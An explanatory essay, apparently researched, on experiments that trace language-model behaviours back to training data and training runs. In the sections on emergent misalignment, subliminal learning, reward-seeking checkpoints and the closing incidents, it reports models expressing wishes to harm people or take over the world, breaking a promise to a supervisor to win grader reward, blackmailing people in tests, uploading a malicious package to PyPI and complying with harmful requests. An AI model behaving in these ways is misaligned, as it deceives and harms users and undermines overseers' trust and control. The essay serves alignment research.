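Saved records are usually a better source for a model's history than its final weights. If a behaviour appears once during OPEN-1B's training and then stays, a researcher can find the interval in which it first appeared by testing about ten of the 850 or so published checkpoints, halving the remaining range each time. But each interval covers 100 steps, or 472 million tokens, and the cause may lie earlier, because a network may need one ability before it can acquire another. To test a possible cause, the researcher has to change the data and train again from an earlier checkpoint,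 which takes about 25 hours on a single H100 for every 100 steps.

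## Experiments that retrain a model with one thing changed

A historical explanation of a model's behaviour implies that a different past would have produced a different model. Historians can't rerun a war to check such a claim, but researchers can train a network again with one thing changed. They need several runs of each kind, because networks differ somewhat even if only their random seeds do. If the scores of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of n runs of each kind has a standard error of

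σ √(2/n)

If σ is the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same kind, the difference between one run of each kind has a standard deviation of 1.4σ, so a difference of 2σ could easily be chance. A single pair of runs also gives no estimate of σ.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with pretraining that starts on artificial strings of matched brackets. Over three seeds, the ordinary models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests. Starting on brackets added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, far more than the ordinary models' scores varied between seeds. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with only one seed could have concluded either that the brackets help with grammar or that they harm it.

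### What recurs when only the seed changes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest public set of repeated runs. It covers language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. All 50 runs lasted 143,000 steps and used the same text, code and settings. The seed determined the starting weights and how the software shuffled the documents and packed them into batches.

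Models of the same size trained with different seeds had similar average accuracy, except in two runs. The timing of learning was also similar. Models of every size began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, and most of the information about grammar and word meaning appeared in their internal representations by about step 10,000.

Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

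κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. With four equally common options, c is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means that p is 0.625. Two such models would disagree on three questions in eight. A model's overall score may therefore have a robust-process explanation that covers almost any seed, while its mistake on one particular question may depend on the actual sequence of events in its run.

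Both exceptional runs were at the largest size. Their loss suddenly jumped during training, and they finished with lower accuracy. Their weight statistics had departed from the usual course long before the accuracy fell.

Some tests are more sensitive to the seed than others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights differed. Loss on Wikipedia text and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, were fairly stable.

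Models trained from different seeds seem to develop similar internal structure on a large scale but not in detail. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small model responds to different kinds of token and finds the same overall arrangement in four seeds, though it examines only one closely. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites evidence that trained language models keep identifiable traces of their training seed, so similar structure doesn't mean that training has erased the effects of the starting point.

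Each PolyPythias seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so comparing the ten main runs can't separate their effects. The release also included variants meant to differ only in their starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that those variants had not used different starting seeds, and trained two replacements. Anyone who relied on the original variants could have wrongly concluded that starting weights make no difference.

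### When two runs become committed to the same solution

Seed studies show that chance matters but not when. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then mixed the final weights W₁ and W₂ of the two copies in varying proportions:

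W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

They measured the mixed network's error at 30 values of α between 0 and 1. They counted the copies as having reached the same solution if the error never rose by two percentage points or more along the line. They used three sets of starting weights, with three data orders for each.

When the copies separated at the very start, mixing them usually gave a network no better than random guessing. The exception was a small network for handwritten digits, which was stable from the beginning. The others became stable later:

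| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

(An epoch is one pass through the data.) Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could have produced this pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the CIFAR-10 networks and trained every pair for the full length after the split. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

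Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that an extremely small change to the weights, if made early enough in training, reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge. This sensitivity fades quickly. Rounding differences between machines also change the weights slightly, so they may matter most at the start of training.

Important changes may still happen after the first fifth of training. Both copies continue to see the same images but in a different order, so the experiment tests sensitivity to the order of the images, not to their content. Two networks in the same region can also differ in their exact weights and in some of their answers.

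### Removing text before training starts

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final phase. The researchers used some of the remaining text twice so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered baseline.

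To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used public biology questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, but always picking the longest one scores 46%. They therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models performed at chance on that version, and their general knowledge was as good as the baseline's.

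The knowledge also seems to be missing rather than hidden. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the filtered models were still substantially resistant to learning it. By contrast, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model quickly stopped working, even with fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The filtered models could still answer well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they could understand the facts they lacked.

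This is good evidence that the baseline model got its knowledge from the removed text as a whole, but it doesn't show which documents were responsible. The word list was crude, and when a trained classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase, it approved nearly half of them. The main comparison also has only one model for each version of the data. However, a second model, trained with the classifier in that phase, showed a similar lack of knowledge, so the random seed is unlikely to explain the result.

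A related experiment shows how unreliable untested explanations of how data affects a model can be. The researchers expected that teaching the model false biology would work even better than filtering out true biology. The false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on them often raised those models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to use hints in the questions.

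*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests when added text has the most effect. The researchers filtered discussion of AI out of the pretraining data and added synthetic text about well-behaved AI at different stages. After further training, models told that they were AI assistants chose misaligned answers 8.8% of the time if the text had been present throughout pretraining, 14.1% if it came in a middle phase and 12.3% if it came in later training. The best time to add the text depended partly on the prompt. Adding it throughout also worked best with two other prompts that described the model as an assistant, but with a prompt that only explained how to answer, the late addition gave the lowest rate, 9.1% against 12.8%.

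### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Experiments on fine-tuning take much less computation, because they repeat only the last stage of training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. On unrelated questions, the tuned model sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team selected afterwards, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

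The original study had two controls. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the secure and insecure data sets share less than 5% of their prompts, so they differ in the requests as well as the answers. In the second control, users asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes. This removed most of the effect, which suggests the cause is insecure code given to people who didn't ask for it.

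That second control has since turned out to be less clean. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the teaching version produced significantly more misalignment than the untuned model. In the paper's own measurements, the ordinary insecure code did not consistently produce more misalignment than the teaching version. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses a better design for other topics, with twelve further data sets on subjects such as medical and legal advice, each with a control that has the same prompts and good answers.

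Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment on GPT-4o and confirmed the effect. They then fine-tuned 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each, and had another model score from 0 to 10 how they completed 240 neutral sentence openings. With both seeds, only two of the 12 were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code. Three more showed the effect with only one seed, so a single-seed study could have either found or missed it in those models.

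The same data therefore affects different models differently, and part of the reason must be what happened before the fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning helps predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. Changing the pretraining data doesn't necessarily prevent emergent misalignment, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that models pretrained on each of the four data mixtures in *Alignment Pretraining* still developed it after narrow fine-tuning.

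The length of fine-tuning matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every few steps and looked for the last one before misalignment became statistically significant. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. They conclude that the misalignment comes from overtraining and is avoidable. The evidence for this is strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the last safe checkpoint came at step 8 of 40. In three of the seven affected runs, it came at step 28 or later, which is not early in training. Some misalignment may also have been present before it became statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules and found none that gave better broad alignment at the same or lower training loss. The two results are compatible if the misalignment comes with learning the last part of the task.

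### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A person reading the data in these experiments could at least guess what it might teach, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where that is impossible, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) explains the design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except properly formatted numbers. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of the model.

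Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point, and the core of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting weights by a small change δ, and let J be the matrix that says how much each output changes with each weight. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

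δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

which cannot be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J and the guarantee would disappear. The original experiments accordingly found no transfer between models with different starting points.

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the basic effect in the open model Qwen2.5-7B with five fine-tuning seeds. The largest effects involved politicians. Students of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for control students. The effect was weaker in Gemma, almost absent in Ministral, and reversed for some animals in Qwen. A simple classifier could barely distinguish numbers generated by a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal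 Learning* (2026) reports that the student often picks up related preferences as well as the teacher's own.

The effect is fragile, and researchers disagree about how general it is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on fine-tuning with LoRA's small add-on matrices. Transfer was strongest for matrices of intermediate size and vanished when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves 50% of the time when the test used the same standard introduction as the training, and 13% when it had none. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while adjusting all the weights of a smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

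They also tested whether a shared starting point is necessary. Using Pythia models with 160 million weights, they varied the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They scored each student by the probability it gave to the teacher's animal.

| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
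| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even when students share neither starting weights nor training text with their teacher, far more of them beat every control than would be expected by chance. The claim that a trait passes *only* between models with the same origin is therefore false, although it passes much more easily between copies of one model. Sharing only starting weights also doesn't always help more than sharing only training text. Among OLMo models with a billion weights, students that shared only the starting weights gained 2.1 points, while those that shared only the text gained 3.4. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, which may mean that the weak effect occurs only in favourable settings. Tang and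 colleagues tried many settings, and their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the students' general language ability.

Training on the same numbers can have a large effect on one student and almost none on another. An explanation of a student's preference based on its training history would therefore have to include which model wrote the text and how that model was related to the student, as well as the text itself.

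### Comparing checkpoints from one run

Researchers who can't repeat a large model's training may still be able to compare its checkpoints. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They wanted to find out whether later checkpoints aimed more for high scores from the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's answers in training.

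This is hard to see from behaviour alone, because the grader usually rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that set the two against each other. In one copy the documents said that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and in another they said the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use single marks, the measure is

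gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of four authorities and two directions. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints. The gap changed little in pairings without the grader, such as users against European Union law, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any invented document.

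A further test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the scale above, the gap is 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one.

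The invented documents are an intervention, so the experiment is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what each checkpoint does. But nobody varied the stage of training independently, and the late checkpoint also had more practice, more ability and different recent tasks. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, such as longer reasoning or better absorption of the documents, and found that none accounted for the trend. However, they had only one run, and another researcher, vigji, found no such effect when trying to replicate the result on Olmo 3. A stronger test would branch from the early checkpoint, as Frankle and colleagues did with image classifiers, and continue training with different rewards.

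They came closer to this with two open models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. On one coding feature, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. But they compared these models with the originals, not with versions trained equally long on tasks where cheating was impossible, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rewarded cheating from that of more reinforcement learning.

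Tang and colleagues paired teachers from one stage of pretraining with students from another, this time training the students on the teachers' probabilities for each next token. Teachers from step 2,000 could pass on a preference to later students. Later teachers had stronger preferences but passed on almost nothing to a student from step 2,000, so it was the early student that prevented the transfer. Pairing teachers and students only from the same stage would not have separated the student's effect from the teacher's.

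### Whether small models speak for large ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the current leading ones, since repeating a run dozens of times is affordable only at small sizes. Some results carry over well across the sizes tested. In PolyPythias, measures of how linguistic information develops during training correlated at 0.94 or higher between model sizes. A statistical description of training phases, fitted to models with as few as 31 million weights, could also identify the two bad runs at 410 million, though it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to do so reliably. None of the 40 smaller runs had gone wrong in that way, so studying only the smaller models would not have revealed the problem.

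Emergent misalignment from insecure code shows more clearly that experiments on small models can miss an effect. Both of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently susceptible have more than 200 billion weights, and the effect correlated with size (r = 0.67), so an experiment on models with 8 billion weights would probably have found nothing. Other factors matter too, since they cite a study in which training on bad medical advice made a model with 32 billion weights misaligned in about 42% of its answers.

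An effect can also appear in both small and large models but work differently in each. To find out how number lists pass on a teacher model's preference in subliminal learning, Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had shuffled the numbers in a similar test on GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial OpenAI model, and most of the effect disappeared. Filtering out unusual number frequencies might therefore protect a small model from the transfer but have little effect on a large one.

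An experiment on a small model can show that a cause can produce an effect, but a negative result is weak evidence about large models. In the filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, models with 6.9 billion weights did not acquire the missing biology from the remaining text, but a much more capable model might infer some of it from ordinary biology and chemistry.

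## Tracing a behaviour back through a finished training run

Most developers can't afford to retrain a large model every time they want to know why it does something, so they work backwards from the finished model. They can estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, search the training text for passages that match that output, or go through their records of the run.

### Estimating the influence of one example

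An influence function estimates how much some measurement of a model would change if one training example had been missing. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, give the score of example i as

I(i) = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

f is the measurement, such as the loss on a sentence the model wrote. ∇f is its gradient, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. The formula uses the inverse of H because removing an example shifts the weights furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted change in f when example i is removed.

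Suppose a model has one weight, w, and each of its 100 training examples is a number that w should match, with squared error as the loss. The best w is the average of the numbers, say 4. For an example with the value 7, the gradient is 2 × (4 − 7) = −6, and H is 2. If f is w, the score is −6/2 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing this example would change w by −3/100 = −0.03. The average of the other 99 numbers is 3.9697, so the true change is −0.0303.

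The estimate is this good because the loss is a simple bowl with w at the bottom. The loss of a large network has a more complicated shape, and its Hessian may have no inverse. Heo and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and add a small constant to its diagonal.

That matrix is still far too large to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of the matrix has about 280 trillion entries. A method called EK-FAC ignores the interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part with two tables of 16.8 million entries each, plus a correction. The gradients are large too. For a model with 8 billion weights, one example's gradient takes 16 gigabytes, so a million examples would need 16 petabytes.

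Heo and colleagues compress each gradient to under 16 kilobytes by keeping fewer directions and storing only the sign of each number. For models with up to 32 billion weights, they checked the compressed scores against uncompressed EK-FAC scores rather than retraining, so they couldn't detect errors in EK-FAC itself. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to four models with up to 52 billion weights and also checked its results against a substitute for retraining. The patterns of influence varied so much with model size that the researchers were unsure whether their conclusions held for the larger assistant whose answers they wanted to explain.

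Researchers can test influence estimates directly on small models by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and repeating this with many different subsets. They calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss, which is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are guesses. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found that earlier methods reached only about 0.25 for an image classifier and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

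### Why the exact calculation goes back through the run

Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the same two tests. It calculates the influence exactly instead of approximating it from the final weights, so it has to go back through every training step.

In the one-weight network that learns to turn 2 into 6, an example's effect on the final weight depends on how many steps follow it. Each step shrinks the distance between w and 3 by 40%. If an example pushes w up by 0.1 and two more steps follow, 0.036 of the push is left at the end. If ten steps follow, only 0.0006 is left. The same push has about 60 times as much effect in the first case, and the final weight alone isn't enough to determine which case applies.

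In a large network, the factor isn't a constant 0.6. A training step can shrink a change in one direction and magnify it in another, depending on the weights and the batch at that step. MAGIC therefore applies the chain rule one step at a time:

∂f/∂sₜ = ∂f/∂sₜ₊₁ × ∂sₜ₊₁/∂sₜ

Here sₜ is the state of training at step t, meaning the weights and any running averages the update rule uses. The calculation starts with how f depends on the final state and works backwards one step at a time. At each step it also computes the contribution of each example in that batch, and an example's influence is the sum of its contributions.

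Going backwards through training requires the model's earlier states in reverse order. Storing all of them would take too much space, so the software keeps a few and recomputes the rest. In practice, answering one question takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. If that ratio held for OPEN-1B, whose training run would cost about $100,000 to repeat, one question would cost $300,000 to $500,000. An investigator who already suspects a particular document would do better to retrain once without it. But MAGIC scores every training example in one backward pass, so it can find influential examples that nobody suspected.

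Nobody has proved that an exact calculation must go through the whole training run. When the loss is bowl-shaped, a formula can give the exact answer from the final weights alone, but no such formula is known for deep networks.

MAGIC also needs a repeatable run. If the starting weights and data order can vary, the training data determine only how models turn out on average, so no method can predict from the data alone what one particular model would have done. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change to the data roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training methods aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point is often enough to fix this, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps, when runs are often most sensitive to small changes.

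The method's predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the original data set. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues measured this in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), using 300 retrained models for each comparison. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the retrained models' results was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For the fine-tuning of a language model with 92 million weights, it was above 0.99 in both cases.

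Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed to answer many questions. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of questions, and a suitable set of mixtures contains much of the information about the individual questions. With 100 passes for 500 questions, the correlation was 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model, about half the full method's accuracy. None of these experiments with language models covered pretraining, so it is unknown how well exact influence works for a whole large run.

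### Facts with many sources

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested whether influence estimates find the right documents when those documents are already known. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. These facts appeared nowhere else, so the documents stating them had to be the source of the model's answers.

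TRAK, an approximate method, found about 90% of the sources when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the questions reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. An ordinary search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the source documents.

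Part of the problem is that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact, p may be 0.99 for the token that states it, so that token adds almost nothing to the document's score. The method then averages over the whole document, most of which is irrelevant. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus lookalikes, this raised the share of sources found by a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%.

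Repeated facts are hard to trace even with better scores. If 50 documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them leaves 49, and the model's answer hardly changes. The true influence of each document may be close to zero even though the answer depends on all of them together. For a widely repeated fact, it makes more sense to estimate the influence of the whole group.

### Passages that match the output

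Searching for matching text takes far less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares an OLMo model's answer with the model's entire training data. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The search takes 4.5 seconds on average.

The search is fast because the developers have already sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of "the 1962 World Fair" are therefore next to one another in the list. For each position in the model's answer, the software finds where the rest of the answer would fit in the list. The longest match must be the entry just before or just after that place, so the software doesn't need to check any others.

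Most matches are common phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only the rarest and longest, at most 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by the words they share with the prompt and the answer. In one example, the model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the line "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits. In another, a step in the model's solution to a competition problem appeared word for word in data from a later stage of training.

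Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as causes of the output. The model may have learned the line from the hobbit story, but it might have written the same line without that document, from other stories or general knowledge of English. The match shows only that the words were in the training data.

Training data can also cause a behaviour without sharing any words with it. In experiments on subliminal learning, lists of numbers gave models a preference for owls, and a search for "owl" in those lists would have found nothing. A search can miss even direct copying if the model changes some of the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so for passages longer than 15 tokens the system ranked the true source much lower than a competing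 method did.

### OpenAI's goblins

Developers have records besides the training text, including the model's answers during reinforcement learning and the rewards those answers received. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company used such records to investigate why its models kept mentioning goblins.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to have them included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

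The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where the mentions of goblins were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful with language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

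The instruction explained some of this, but the mentions seemed to be increasing with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training was also contributing. The company used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the data sets.

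This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had probably spread from answers given with the instruction to those given without it. Later training could then have reinforced the habit, because OpenAI fine-tunes on some of the model's own answers. If these included rewarded answers with goblins, the next model would mention goblins more often. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

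OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data containing the creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had the Nerdy option but mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added a written instruction for Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for clearly relevant creatures.

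### What OpenAI tested and what it inferred

Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which confirms that the personality was producing many of them. But this changed the finished model's instructions, not its training, so it doesn't test whether the reward caused the habit.

The evidence that the reward caused the behaviour comes from comparing records, and it is strong because the answers with and without creature words were for the same tasks. The Price equation also implies that such a reward would tend to make the creature words spread. But OpenAI doesn't report training a model with and without the reward to measure its effect.

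The cause of the spread beyond the Nerdy personality is less certain. Suppose mentions rose from 1% to 3% of answers with the instruction and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. Transfer could produce this pattern, but so could a separate cause that tripled both rates, such as another reward that favoured whimsical writing. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

The loop through the fine-tuning data is also an inference, because the presence of goblins in GPT-5.5's data doesn't show how much they contributed. OpenAI could test both explanations by starting four training runs from an earlier checkpoint, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and the creature examples, and counting how often each resulting model mentions goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so the effect of those changes can't separate the two explanations.

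### A harmful habit traced to preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) did include retraining. It examines OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model refused certain harmful requests at one stage of training, but after the next stage it complied if the request also contained a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Nobody had planted this behaviour for the study.

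The stage in between used 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one accepted and one rejected, to teach the model which kind to prefer. Xiao and Aranguri looked for the pairs responsible in four steps:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered.
2. They ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint, recorded its internal activity, and subtracted the activity for the refusal from the activity for the harmful answer. The average of these differences represented the change in behaviour.
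3. For each training pair, they subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the accepted one.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference pointed in the same direction as the change in behaviour.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. This was only a correlation, so the researchers changed the data and repeated the training stage from the earlier checkpoint. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. The data came from 20 language models, and leaving out everything from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%.

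The swap is the most informative of these tests because the model still saw the same requests and answers, and only the preference changed. It is good evidence that these pairs, as a group, helped cause the behaviour. But the 30,000 pairs are 8% of the data, so the result doesn't identify a few responsible examples, and removing the pairs left more than a third of the behaviour.

### What makes a behaviour traceable

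The goblin case was unusually easy to trace. OpenAI could count the behaviour with a word search, and most of it came from one small group of responses. The company had kept the model's answers from training along with their rewards, so it could compare answers to the same task, and one reward stood out. OpenAI also only had to explain why its models had begun to mention goblins more often, rather than everything the models had learned.

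Good records aren't enough if the other conditions aren't met. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a cybersecurity exercise that should have been offline but was accidentally connected to the internet. Its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic judged this reasoning biased because the model had clear evidence that the internet was real. It then searched the model's training for the origin of the bias.

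The investigation found no single root cause. A word search can't count biased reasoning, so Anthropic had other models classify it, and the researchers had to decide what qualified. Milder forms occurred during the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5, but they fell from 3.4% of episodes early in the run to 2.0% late in it. Comparisons with other models were difficult because their training tasks also differed.

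Anthropic tested one factor by branching from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more bias, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1. A branch with more training tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries averaged about 2.8. The extra tasks evidently help, but this doesn't show where the bias came from, because they could reduce it without removing its original cause.

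The same distinction applies to an earlier investigation of why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely from science fiction about badly behaved AI, because their safety training had hardly covered such situations. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This supports the view that stories can affect the behaviour, but nobody tested the suspected cause by removing the science fiction and retraining.

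A very small share of the training data can cause a narrow behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model that sometimes denied true facts, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this to about 250 of its 940,000 fine-tuning examples, which corrected questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. When they retrained the model after removing these examples or adding similar questions with true premises, the false denials became less common. Removing the larger data set that contained the 250 examples also lowered the rate, so the examples weren't the only cause.

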